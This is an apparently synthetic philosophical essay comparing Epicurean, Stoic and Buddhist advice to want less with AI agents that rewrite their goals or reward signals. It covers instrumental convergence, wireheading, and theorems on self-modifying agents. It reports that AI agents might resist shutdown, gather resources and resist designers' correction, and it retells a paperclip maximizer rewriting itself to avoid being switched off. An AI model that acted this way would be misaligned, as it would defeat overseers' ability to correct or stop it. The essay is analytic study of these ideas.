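# Goals about one's inner states and the option of changing desires instead of the world

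## Two ways to close the gap between what is wanted and what is the case

Someone who wants 10 units of something and has 6 can close the gap by changing the world to get 4 more, or by changing their own desire so that they want only 6. Either way, they end up with as much as they want.

For more than two thousand years, philosophers have recommended wanting less. Epicurean, Stoic and Buddhist teachers each trained people to change their desires in order to reach a state of mind, such as tranquillity or an end to craving. Researchers in artificial intelligence have noted a similar possibility in programs that can alter themselves. Such a program might satisfy its goal by rewriting the goal, or the signal that reports success, and leave everything else as it was. A person or program that can become content with what it has seems to have no reason to seek more, and perhaps no reason to want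 several other things that agents usually want, such as power or a long life.

The best-known statement of the advice comes from Epicurus, who founded a school in Athens around 300 BC. It survives in Letter 21 of *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, which the Roman Stoic wrote to his friend Lucilius more than three centuries later. Epicurus told Idomeneus, a minister of state, how to make Pythocles rich: "do not add to his store of money ..." Seneca thought the point too clear to need explaining, but he warned Lucilius not to confine it to money. Subtracting from Pythocles' desires would also make him honourable without more honours, give him lasting pleasure without more pleasures, and give him a full life without more years. A Greek version, as translated in *Epicurus Fragment 135 Usener* (2014), is slightly more modest, because it says a man grows rich by cutting away *most* of his wants.

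The advice is surprising partly because it seems to reverse the way a desire normally works. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit": a belief should match the world, whereas the world should match a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a true belief as one that has the world right, and a satisfied desire as one that the world has come to match. So someone who believes there are 10 units in the cupboard and counts 6 ought to drop the belief. Someone who wants 10 and counts 6 has made no mistake, and would ordinarily get 4 more.

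Philosophers still dispute what this metaphor literally means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). Some take it as a claim about whether an attitude ought to conform to the world or the world to the attitude. Michael Smith takes it as a claim about causes. On his view, which *A State of Besire* (2021) summarises, a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist. On both readings, Pythocles would be treating his desire somewhat as people treat beliefs, by revising it to fit what he has.

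Most of the oddness goes away if Pythocles also has a desire about his desire for money. His wish for money is a first-order desire, a desire for some object or outcome. He may also wish that he wanted money less, and philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call a desire about one's own desires second-order. His craving for money is then one of the facts he wants to change, so by reducing it he satisfies a desire in the ordinary direction, changing the facts to fit the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that second-order desires usually serve some other end. Its example is a man who would like to yell at a drunk outside his window but wants not to act on the urge, because he does not want rocks thrown through the glass. Pythocles would likewise need a reason to want to want less, most obviously that he would like to be content.

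### Where an agent can intervene

Wanting less is one of four things that the person with 6 units might do. Satisfaction normally comes at the end of a chain. There is some amount of the thing in the world. The agent takes in information about it and forms a belief, compares the belief with what it wants, and some mechanism (a feeling in a person, a stored number in a machine) registers how well they match. An agent can interfere at any link, and the 10-and-6 case shows the difference it makes:

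| Where the agent acts | Amount it has | Amount it believes it has | Amount it wants | What the mechanism registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere yet | 6 | 6 | 10 | A shortfall of 4 |
| The world | 10 | 10 | 10 | Satisfaction |
| Its information | 6 | 10 | 10 | Satisfaction |
| Its desires | 6 | 6 | 6 | Satisfaction |
| The mechanism itself | 6 | 6 | 10 | Satisfaction |

A man who pays someone to send him flattering bank statements, and then manages to forget the arrangement, has acted on his information. A drug that produces a feeling of success while the want and the shortfall both remain acts on the mechanism, and AI researchers call the machine equivalent wireheading. In the first case the man's belief about his money is false, and in the second the feeling of success is false because the want hasn't been met. A person who comes to want only 6 makes no such error. They know there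 are 6 and register satisfaction because that matches what they want. This is why wanting less has a better reputation than self-deception, even though both leave the world unchanged.

Nobody could tell from the last column alone which of the four the agent had done. Whether that matters depends on what the agent originally wanted.

### Goals about oneself and goals about the world

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. A goal can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father wants his child to do well partly for the child's own sake and partly because he would lose sleep if the child were doing badly.

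So far as the father cares about the child, his goal is world-directed, because whether he achieves it depends on the world outside him, whatever he feels or believes. So far as he cares about his sleep, he has an inner-state goal, which he achieves by being in a certain condition himself. Normally, both goals give him reason to help with the school fees. But if someone offers him a sleeping pill, taking it would serve only the second goal. A father who took the pill and considered the whole matter closed would show that the child's welfare had only ever been a means to his sleep.

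The same choice arises in designing a machine. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If a designer tells the robot to make the register as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. Omohundro argued that this problem does not arise if the designer states the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. Robots with these two goals might play identically for years, until the one told to maximize the register found out how to write to it.

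### Instrumental convergence, and an apparent exception

Omohundro used the chess robot mainly to make a different point, which is why inner-state goals are of interest beyond ethics. Omohundro (2008) predicted that the robot, unless someone designed it very carefully, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. The prediction rests on the robot's goal of winning games, not on malice or a built-in wish to live. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that ranks futures by games won will rank that future very low. Computing power improves its search and money buys chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both. Omohundro's general premise, stated in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually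 allows a better outcome.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever their final goals are. He listed five such means. An agent with a goal about the future has reason to survive, because it can then help achieve that goal. It has reason to keep its final goals unchanged, because a later self with other goals will not work for the present ones. It also has reason to improve its reasoning and knowledge, improve its technology, and acquire resources.

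Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests a felt urge. People in modern societies, for example, file tax returns because it helps them do nearly everything else they want to do, but they have no drive to file them.

Not everyone accepts the list or the reasoning. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and doubts that the accounts philosophers have offered will support the alarming conclusions. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute goal preservation. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is at no point failing to take the means to its goals, because once it drops the goal, the goal is no longer its own. If they are right, an agent with an ordinary world-directed goal is less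 protected against abandoning it than Bostrom supposed. The agent would still have reason to survive and acquire resources, at least as long as it keeps the goal.

The importance of the premise about resources is easiest to see in the formal version. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a universe into regions and give an agent a utility function, which assigns each state of the universe a number for how good it is by the agent's standards. They suppose that the agent is indifferent to what happens in one of the regions. Let *u* be the highest total utility it can reach in all the other regions without extra resources. They prove that if the agent could take resources from the region it is indifferent to without any lasting loss, and these would make possible a plan worth strictly more than *u*, then every optimal plan takes something from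 that region.

If the agent's goal is to be content and it can set its own wants, it can want the 6 it already has and be as content as possible. No plan is then worth more than *u*, because the agent can reach the best outcome without extra resources, so the theorem does not imply that it will take the other 4. (The published model leaves the agent's mind out of its regions, so this application treats the mind as an additional region.) The agent may still take them, but it does not have to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that wherever resources are free, an indifferent agent has at least one optimal plan that collects some.

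The case for the other goals on Bostrom's list also seems weaker. Better technology matters less to someone who needs little from it. An agent that aims at contentment has no reason to preserve its first-order desires, since it can change them to serve that aim, though it may want to preserve the aim itself. Even survival looks less pressing if Seneca is right that a life can be full without being longer.

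Bostrom and Omohundro, who founded the argument, both noticed that some agents would have reasons to change their own goals. Bostrom allowed that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Omohundro imagined a system whose utility is the total future time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, so it does best by rewriting that function. He called this very obscure and probably not a system anyone would want to design. But many people have wanted above all to be free of wanting, which is a broadly similar goal.

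Bostrom also warned against inferring too quickly that an agent with modest needs will behave modestly. He thought it unwarranted to suppose that a superintelligence with no competitors would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computing power to run its mind and perhaps a virtual reality, partly because it could also use surplus resources for backups and defences. That worry concerns an agent that has already secured its inner state and wants to keep it. A more basic difficulty is whether an agent can secure that state with so few resources.

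### Hunger

Hunger is an inner state, so an animal that aims not to be hungry has an inner-state goal by the definition above. Yet animals forage, fight over feeding grounds and store food for the winter, which are all clear examples of acquiring resources. Inner-state goals therefore don't always come with the shortcut of changing the desire instead of the world.

A squirrel cannot change its desire for food, because it has no access to its hunger or to the mechanism that produces it. Its body makes it hungry when food runs short, relieves the hunger when it eats, and makes it hungry again some hours later. The squirrel can only act on the world, and because the hunger returns, it makes sense to store food as well as find it.

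Seneca ends the letter about Pythocles on this point. He says we owe nothing to the desires we can postpone, chasten and check, but the belly "will not listen to advice". He is fairly cheerful about this, because he thinks of the belly as a creditor who will go away for a small sum, as long as we give it what we owe and not everything we could afford.

To include this in the 10-and-6 case, suppose a person can train the want down from 10, but no lower than some floor. If the floor is 6 or below, the person can close the whole gap by wanting less. If it is 8, wanting less closes half the gap, and the other 2 units have to come from outside. If it is 10, as is roughly true for the squirrel, all 4 units have to come from outside, and the fact that the goal is an inner state doesn't change what the agent must get.

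According to Seneca (*Moral Letters* 18.6), Epicurus ate very sparingly at fixed intervals to find out whether he fell short of complete happiness, by how much, and whether the shortfall was worth great effort to make up. He boasted in a letter that he lived on less than a penny, while his companion Metrodorus, who had not yet made so much progress, needed a whole one. The amounts come from a secondhand boast and shouldn't be treated as data, but they fit what one would expect. Both men needed something, and although they belonged to the same school, the one with more practice needed less.

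Bostrom observes that people usually seek far more than their biological needs require, and he attributes much of the excess to social concerns such as status, friends and influence. These wants are the most likely candidates for Epicurus's subtraction of desires, and a person who gave them up could probably do without most of what other people spend their lives getting.

So we learn fairly little from knowing that an agent's goal concerns its own inner state. We also need to know how far the agent can edit that state and how much the state will still depend on outside supplies. A program that can rewrite its own goal might be able to reduce its wants without limit, while one that can't could be as badly placed as the squirrel. An agent can change its desires instead of the world only as far as its inner state is editable. For any needs it can't edit away, it has the same reasons as the chess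 robot to find supplies and keep them.

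## When changing a desire counts as achieving a goal

Suppose Anna's friend is seriously ill and Anna wants her to recover. If Anna made herself stop wanting this, her friend would be just as ill, and Anna would not have achieved her goal. So even someone who can change a desire at will does not always achieve a goal by doing so.

If Anna's goal were instead to have no unmet desires, losing her desire for her friend to recover would achieve it as well as the recovery would. People easily confuse the two goals because "I want my desires to be satisfied" is ambiguous. It may be shorthand for all the particular things Anna wants, such as for her friend to recover and for it to stay dry on Saturday. Or it may express a further desire, to be a person whose desires match her circumstances, which she can fulfil by changing either the desires or the circumstances.

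Whether someone has unmet desires depends partly on the outside world. If Anna wants her friend to recover and wrongly believes this has happened, she may feel content even though her desire is unmet. But if she stops wanting it, she has neither the unmet desire nor the discontent it could cause, whatever happens to her friend.

### A pill and an addiction

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson described a case that separates the two goals. In it, he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will instantly remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are so easy to satisfy that the pill will leave him better satisfied over his whole life. The pill involves no deception, because he really will get the sermons and the television.

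If Arneson's final goal is to have satisfied desires, he should take the pill. But if he cares about Sam, the pill does nothing for Sam, who would lose a husband. John Rawls used the term "bare persons" for people who would give up any attachment or loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. Most people would presumably refuse the pill, which suggests that they are not bare persons and that they don't value their attachments only for the satisfaction they bring. Whether the pill would be good for Arneson is a separate question, since people can be wrong about what is good for them. His being glad afterwards wouldn't settle it, because a pill that replaces all of someone's desires can make them glad of almost anything.

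Derek Parfit's case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), adds a desire instead of removing some. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, but he will supply the drug for the rest of your life, so you can always satisfy the desire at once. The desire, the injection and the after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, although the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. If satisfied desires were worth accumulating, this would be an excellent offer, because it would give you 365 strong, fully satisfied desires a year. Parfit thought almost nobody would welcome it.

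Someone who wants to have no unmet desires can agree with him. The addiction creates a need and then meets it, which leaves the number of unmet desires where it was, and it adds a risk that the supply will fail. So "satisfaction" covers at least two goals, which recommend different things:

| Goal | Anna's friend recovers | Anna stops wanting her to | Anna takes Parfit's drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| That her friend recover | Achieved | Not achieved | No effect |
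| To have no unmet desires | Achieved | Achieved | No gain, some risk |
| To have as much satisfied desire as possible | Gain | No gain | Gain |

Epicurus's advice to have fewer desires suits the goal in the middle row. A person with the goal in the bottom row would do better to take up many interests that are easy to satisfy.

### A chess program that can rewrite its goal

The same question arises for a program that can edit its own code, and there researchers can answer it with proofs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* whether an agent that can replace its utility function would want to.

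Their agent acts in steps. At each step it performs an action and then receives a percept, which is what it observes in response. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A utility function gives each history a score from 0 to 1, and the agent cares about the sum of its scores over an endless future. It discounts later scores by multiplying them by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, for example, a score of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after. The most an agent can get is the total from scoring 1 at every step, which is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), or 10 in this example.

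To allow for self-modification, Everitt and colleagues define each action as a combination of something the agent does in the world, such as moving a chess piece, and the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent keeps its goal by choosing the function it already has. It can adopt any available goal at any moment without penalty, which is more than any real program could do. Everitt and colleagues exaggerate on purpose, because if an agent with this much freedom would still decline to change its goal, then so would one with less.

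In their example, a generally intelligent program plays chess through a text interface. It types a move, such as "Knight F3", and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either player has just won, and the program's utility function returns the latest reward. The designer expects the program to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the instruction "return 1". If it does, the new function gives every history the highest possible score, including those in which the program loses every game.

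### Whose standards apply to the future

Whether the program should type the command depends on how it values a future in which it has a different goal. It might score that future by its present utility function or by the one it will have then. When it predicts its own future actions, it also may or may not take into account that a new goal would change them. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent based on these two differences.

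In the formulas below, *h′* is the history after the next action and percept, E is the expected value, and uₜ and uₜ₊₁ are the present and next utility functions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and π and πₜ₊₁ are the present and next policies. V is the value of everything after the next step. The agent scores those later steps by its present utility function if V has the subscript t, and otherwise scores each step by the function it will have just adopted.

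Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9 and that the program averages 0.6 per step when it plays to win, but 0.1 once every move serves its goal equally well. Suppose also that it can make one last good move in the same step as it rewrites its goal.

| Agent | Value of the next action | If it keeps its goal | If it switches to "return 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁(*h′*) + γV(*h′*, π)] | 6 | 10 |
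| Ignorant | E[uₜ(*h′*) + γVₜ(*h′*, π)] | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | E[uₜ(*h′*) + γVₜ(*h′*, πₜ₊₁)] | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It gets 6 by playing chess (0.6 per step, summed over the discounted future) and 10 by switching utility functions. More generally, no policy is better for a hedonistic agent than one that always selects the utility function returning 1 (Theorem 14). Every term in the agent's sum is then 1, so the sum is 1/(1−γ), which is the maximum because no utility function can return more than 1. This holds whatever else the agent does. It also holds for a version of the agent that correctly predicts how its behaviour will change, so the agent doesn't rewrite its goal through lack of foresight. It may know that it will start losing at chess, but it doesn't count this as a loss because it judges those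 future games by its new utility function, which returns 1 whether it wins or loses.

Adding the same amount to every score in a utility function ordinarily makes no difference, because the agent still ranks its options in the same order. A function that always returns 1 and a function that always returns 0 both describe an agent with no preferences. Oddly, the hedonistic agent in the example values the first at 10 and the second at 0. An agent that aimed only to have no unmet preferences would value both equally, since it would have no preferences under either. The hedonistic agent is therefore closer to the bottom row of the table about Anna than to the middle one.

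The ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if its present policy would go on choosing them. It values both options at 6 because it expects to go on playing well either way. According to Theorem 15, if two policies differ only in one self-modification, an ignorant agent gives them the same value. Everitt and colleagues prove this by showing that the agent predicts the same actions in the world under both policies, and therefore expects the same percepts and scores. The agent may therefore damage itself by accident, since it sees no difference between a harmless change to its code and a ruinous one.

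The realistic agent correctly predicts that "return 1" would make it careless, and it judges the result by its current utility function. Switching is worth 0.6 for the last good move plus 0.9 times 1, the value of playing carelessly from then on. The total is 1.5, so the agent keeps its goal. More generally, by Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

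The proof starts with an agent that has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy. Suppose that after at least one possible percept, the new policy would do worse than the original by the original utility function. Because the model gives every possible percept some probability, the agent expects less utility from adopting the new policy than from making the same move and keeping the original policy. It therefore rejects the new policy and is still acting optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies.

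Theorem 16 allows some self-modification. A realistic agent may, for example, speed up its code as long as its choices remain equally good. The guarantee covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. It also covers only changes to the utility function, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program that sends the rewards. Everitt and colleagues address that kind of interference in a separate paper.

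They also point out that goal preservation can cause problems. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrong utility function. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning.

### Goals that depend on the agent's own desires

Theorem 16 rests on an assumption that excludes most of the goals that Epicurus or a Buddhist monk would recommend. Under that assumption, the theorem seems to count against changing desires instead of the world, because an agent with foresight and a stable standard refuses the change, and an agent that accepts it looks like a design error.

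Everitt and colleagues assume what they call modification independence (Assumption 8). If two histories contain the same actions in the world and the same percepts, every utility function must give them the same score, even if the agent rewrote its goal in one and not in the other. The agent's beliefs about what it will observe must also be independent of its self-modifications. They had a good reason for the restriction. A utility function that punishes rewriting would easily stop an agent from rewriting itself, and they wanted to show that designers don't need one. For chess the assumption is harmless, because a checkmate is worth the same whatever the winner has done to its code.

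A utility function for contentment, by contrast, violates Assumption 8. Suppose Anna does the same things in two histories and her friend remains ill in both, but in one of them Anna has stopped wanting her friend to recover. Anna is content only in that history, so the utility function has to score the two differently even though the world is the same in both. The agent also can't find out that it has become content by observing itself, since under Assumption 8 its percepts, like its utility, can't depend on its self-modifications.

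Discussions of goal preservation usually concern agents to which the assumption applies fairly naturally. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, describes artificial agents very roughly as systems with "goals in the external world". Its example of goal preservation is a paperclip maximizer, and changing what that agent wants doesn't by itself change which paperclips exist.

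The definitions given by Everitt and colleagues suggest how an agent whose fixed goal is its own contentment would behave, though they do not discuss such an agent themselves. The agent would have first-order desires, which it can rewrite at each step, and above them a permanent goal, which scores each moment by how well the agent's desires at that moment are satisfied. If the agent is realistic about the permanent goal, it predicts the effects of its choices correctly and judges the whole future by that goal.

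Its total is then the discounted sum of how satisfied it will be at each step, by the desires it will have at that step, which is the same sum that a hedonistic agent maximizes. So the agent is realistic about its permanent goal and hedonistic about everything else. By the argument for Theorem 14, it can get the full 1/(1−γ) by making its first-order desires easy enough to satisfy. It rewrites those desires because it judges the future by its present standard. The hedonistic chess player and the contented sage could therefore make the same calculation. The chess player is a failure because its designer wanted it to win at chess, whereas the sage may have wanted contentment from the start.

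Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) agree, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, that a rational agent should change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its current one. They think most such changes would probably meet three conditions: the agent expects this benefit, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. All three hold in their story of a paperclip maximizer whose programmers are likely to turn it off. A promise to look after the programmers would not be credible, because the machine would have no reason to keep it once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care about them as much as about paperclips, and lets them see that it has. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they shut it down.

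None of this applies to someone who wants fewer things for the sake of peace of mind, since they could make that change with nobody watching. Miller and colleagues allow for an exception when an agent gets utility directly from changing its utility function. Wanting contentment is close to this exception but doesn't quite fit, because the agent values the state that the change produces rather than the change itself. It could therefore stop changing its desires once it was content, while an agent that valued change itself would continue indefinitely.

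It is also debatable whether such an agent changes its final goal at all. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it proves the conjecture, it starts to pursue something new, but its utility function stays the same. Likewise, a person who gives up wanting money in order to be content still has the goal of being content. Miller and colleagues take a similar view of a machine that manipulates its internal gauge of progress towards some goal instead of making progress. They think the machine's goal was always to raise the number on the gauge, and that we were wrong about what it was.

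That is a sensible reading of the hedonistic chess player, because the formula for its value function shows what it was maximizing before it found the bug. But if we read every case this way, goal preservation would be true by definition, since we could say of any agent that abandoned a goal that it must really have had a different one. We therefore need evidence from before the change about what the goal was. If Anna had repeatedly given up her own peace of mind to help her friend and later stopped caring, it would be implausible to say that peace of mind was all she had ever wanted.

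### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the idea that Theorem 16 settles the matter even for goals like chess, paperclips and a friend's health. Its argument relies on a distinction between means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality in the first way. Because the convergence thesis covers even pointless goals, its defenders can fault an agent that gives up paperclips only for failing to take the means to its ends, not for being mistaken about what is worth wanting.

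It is hard to say when the failure happens. Suppose Anna has to phone a specialist on Tuesday to get her friend treated. On Monday night she takes a pill that stops her caring, and on Tuesday she doesn't phone. On Monday she wanted her friend to recover, but it wasn't yet time to phone. By the time it was, she no longer had a goal that required it. So, according to the timing argument, she was not means-irrational on either day.

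Critics of the paper reply that Anna fails on Monday. She knows then that if she stops caring she won't phone, so continuing to care is itself one of the means to her friend's recovery. On their view, taking the pill is like throwing away the specialist's number. The paper answers that a goal is different from other means, because Anna may fail on Tuesday at something she still wants if she throws away the number, but not if she gives up the goal. The critics consider this irrelevant, because means-irrationality is failing to take the means to what one wants now, whether or not one will still want it when the failure occurs.

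The critics seem to be right in Anna's case because her desire doesn't depend on her continuing to have it. Parfit observed that some desires do. Someone who looks forward to eating cake on Tuesday usually wants the cake only if they still want it on Tuesday, so nothing has gone wrong if they lose their taste for cake on Monday night. But Anna wants her friend to recover whether or not Anna still cares. By the standards she has on Monday, it would be terrible if her friend died and Anna felt fine about it, and the pill makes that outcome more likely.

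The timing argument is much more convincing when applied to an agent that wants to have no unmet desires. That agent treats all its first-order desires the way most people treat a desire for cake. It has reason to satisfy each desire for as long as the desire lasts, and dropping one doesn't leave a goal unachieved.

A defender of the timing argument could accept all this and still say that means-rationality alone doesn't require Anna to judge Tuesday by Monday's standards. Everitt and colleagues offer some support for this. They conclude from their theorems that goal preservation works only if an agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and knows to judge the future by its current utility function. They build the second requirement into the definition of a realistic agent and do not derive it from rationality. The dispute is then whether having a goal already involves judging the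 future by it. For goals about the world, it is hard to see how it could not. If Anna gives no weight today to whether her friend is alive next month, it is unclear in what sense she wants her friend to recover.

Southan, one of the paper's three authors, said in an online discussion that it has a "narrow target". The paper argues only that instrumental rationality does not by itself make an agent preserve its goals, and an advanced AI might still preserve them for other reasons. For example, he found it plausible that people will build systems that judge the future by their present values, partly because humans roughly do the same. But he cautioned that such arguments may not apply to a superintelligence radically unlike anything we know, which the convergence thesis is also meant to cover.

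The disagreement therefore matters less for predicting what agents will do than for deciding what we can infer from their rationality alone. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supports a claim of intermediate strength. It uses decision theory and finds that even if an agent's intrinsic desires are assigned at random, instrumental rationality biases the agent towards choices that preserve those desires, as Bostrom conjectured. This bias allows for exceptions, and an agent that wants above all to be content would be an obvious candidate for one.

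### What an agent that wants contentment would keep

Such an agent does have reason to preserve one goal, contentment itself. A later self that stopped caring about contentment might take up some difficult ambition and be miserable, which is bad by the agent's present standard. The reasoning behind Theorem 16 applies here, though the theorem itself does not, and it has the same exception for harmless changes. If the agent could fix its desires so that nothing would ever disturb them, it would no longer need its wish to be content and would lose nothing by giving that up too.

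An agent whose goal is to stay content would also keep the first-order desires that help it do so. A person who lost all interest in food would still get hungry, and hunger would make them less content, so an appetite is worth keeping. A liking for exercise or the company of calm people is worth keeping for the same reason.

Beyond that, the goal places almost no limits on what the agent desires. An agent that wants only to be satisfied does equally well by wanting nothing, wanting whatever will happen anyway, or wanting sermons and television if it has a reliable supply of both. Theorem 14 has the same feature, since the hedonistic agent gets its maximum whatever it does in the world. So if we know that an agent aims at contentment and can edit its desires freely, we can predict that its desires will be easy to satisfy, but not what they will be or whether we would like them.

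Most people are not like this, because they want other things besides peace of mind. Suppose Anna's friend has a 30% chance of recovering if Anna keeps searching for specialists, and a 10% chance if Anna stops caring and gives up the search. Anna's concern for her friend then gives her a strong reason to keep wanting the recovery, however much it upsets her, and she has to weigh this against her own peace of mind. If the chance is 10% whatever Anna does, that reason disappears, because her desire makes no difference to her friend. Even a slight preference for peace of mind would then be enough reason to let the desire go.

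Many people in Anna's position would still refuse to take a pill to stop wanting a dying friend to live, even if they were sure that wanting it did no good. If so, they must have some goal besides the friend's recovery and their own peace of mind, most likely to remain someone who cares about her. That goal is also about their own inner state, and it gives them a reason to keep a desire they know will never be satisfied.

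## How Epicurean, Stoic and Buddhist training changes desire

Anna could not stop wanting her friend to recover just by deciding to. The chess program can replace its utility function in a single step, but people have to change their desires indirectly, usually over years. Epicureans, Stoics and Buddhists did this partly by correcting beliefs. They thought many desires rest on a mistake about what is worth having, and that such a desire weakens once a person recognises the mistake and practises until recognising it becomes a habit.

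The three schools disagreed about what the mistakes were and what the training was for. Epicurus wanted to be free of pain and disturbance, the Stoics wanted to be good, and the Buddha taught an end to suffering. These aims are easy to confuse because anyone who fully achieved one of them would be calm. But they give a person different reasons to act, and it takes some work to tell which schools wanted calm for its own sake.

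### Epicurus: desires with a limit and desires without one

Epicurus says in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that everything we do is aimed at being free from pain and fear. He calls this goal pleasure, by which he means the absence of bodily pain and mental distress, not drinking parties, sex or expensive fish. The Greek word for the untroubled state of mind is ataraxia. He says that someone free of both pain and distress doesn't need to look for anything else.

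Epicurus's view is unusual because it gives pleasure a maximum. In *Principal Doctrines*, a collection of forty short statements, he holds that pleasure is complete when all pain has gone, and that anything added afterwards varies the pleasure without increasing it. A hungry man who eats bread until he is no longer hungry has had as much pleasure as a banquet would have given him, though with less variety. If pleasure had no maximum, a person who wanted it would always have a reason to get more.

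Modern readers have found this hard to accept. *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life* remarks that the absence of pain "does not sound like much fun" and describes the frustration of sympathetic scholars who find such hedonism too austere. Enjoying oneself and being free of pain are both conditions of the person, so the dispute makes little difference to the kind of goal Epicurus had.

Epicurus divides desires into natural and groundless ones, and the natural ones into necessary and merely natural. A desire may be necessary for happiness, bodily comfort or staying alive. An ancient note preserved with the *Principal Doctrines* gives examples: wanting a drink when thirsty is natural and necessary, wanting costly food is natural but unnecessary, and wanting crowns and public statues of oneself is neither.

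Groundless desires are dangerous because no amount satisfies them. Epicurus says that natural wealth is limited and easy to get, while the wealth of "vain fancies" is always out of reach. Suppose a man believes that being rich will stop him being afraid. He makes a fortune, finds that he is still afraid, and concludes that the fortune was too small. He will keep wanting more money for that reason until he gives up the belief. Epicurus takes a similar view of gluttony in the *Vatican Sayings*, another collection of his remarks (translated by Peter Saint-Andre, 2010). He says that people who call the stomach insatiable are wrong about how much it needs.

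Epicurus didn't classify a desire by its object alone. A taste for good fish is natural and harmless in a man who wouldn't mind going without it. But if he would go to great lengths to get the fish, Epicurus thought, he must be under some illusion about it, and that illusion makes the desire hard to drop.

Epicurus recommended deciding whether to keep a desire by asking what will happen if you get what you want and what will happen if you don't. A hungry man will be comfortable if he eats bread and in pain if he doesn't, so he should keep the desire for bread and satisfy it. Fish would make a pleasant change, but he will be no worse off without it as long as he has bread. Epicurus thought a desire like this, which causes no pain when unsatisfied, was easy to get rid of when its object was hard to obtain or likely to cause harm.

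The desire for a statue is harder to classify, because an ambitious man who never gets one may be miserable for years, which makes his desire look necessary. Epicurus would presumably reply that the man suffers only because he believes he needs the admiration, and that he should ask what would still hurt if he stopped believing it. He would still suffer from hunger, but no longer from lacking a statue. The test is harder to use than it looks, because a person who holds such a false belief is badly placed to answer the question.

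Much of the training therefore consisted of argument. Epicureans studied physics to lose their fear of the gods and the sky, and they learned reasons not to fear death. Epicurus told Menoeceus to go over these lessons day and night, alone and with a like-minded friend. He also recommended getting used to plain food, which keeps people healthy, lets them enjoy an occasional expensive meal more, and makes them less afraid of bad luck. In *Letters to Lucilius*, Seneca describes a visit to Epicurus's garden, where the motto at the gate is that pleasure is the highest good and the caretaker serves guests barley meal and water.

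Epicurus wanted people to be content with little if they did not have much, but he did not want them to live on barley when they had other food. He said we should persuade nature rather than force it, by satisfying the necessary desires, allowing the merely natural ones if they do no harm, and firmly rejecting the harmful ones. An Epicurean therefore keeps most ordinary motives, including an appetite for food and a great fondness for friends. If Anna were an Epicurean, she would still look after her friend, since Epicurus thought we should show our friends sympathy through thoughtful attention instead of lamenting.

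### The Stoics: wanting what nobody can take away

The fullest surviving account of Stoic training comes from Epictetus, a former slave who taught at Nicopolis in western Greece around AD 100 and whose pupil Arrian recorded his teaching. *The Handbook* begins by distinguishing what is up to us (our opinions, desires, aversions and efforts) from what is not (our bodies, property, reputations and public offices). An illness, a thief or an emperor can take these external things from us whatever we do. People who want them will therefore sometimes fail to get what they want, and can avoid such failure by wanting only what is up to them.

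The Stoics held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil, so external things such as health, money and even the life of one's child are "indifferent", meaning neither good nor bad in themselves. On this view, fear and grief are mistakes, because each involves judging that some external thing is bad. A perfectly wise person would make no such judgments and so would have no such passions, a condition the Stoics called apatheia. To reach it, a person has to give up every desire that treats an external thing as good, which includes most of what people want.

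People can change these judgments because, on the Stoic account, they must agree to a judgment before it moves them. Suppose a man sees a consul go by, and it strikes him that the consul must be happy. Epictetus calls this thought an appearance, and the man can accept it, reject it or wait. If he accepts it, he will start to want the office himself. Epictetus told his pupils to say to any upsetting appearance that it was only an appearance, and then to ask whether it concerned something up to them. If it didn't, it was nothing to them. He also advised waiting, since people control themselves more easily after a delay.

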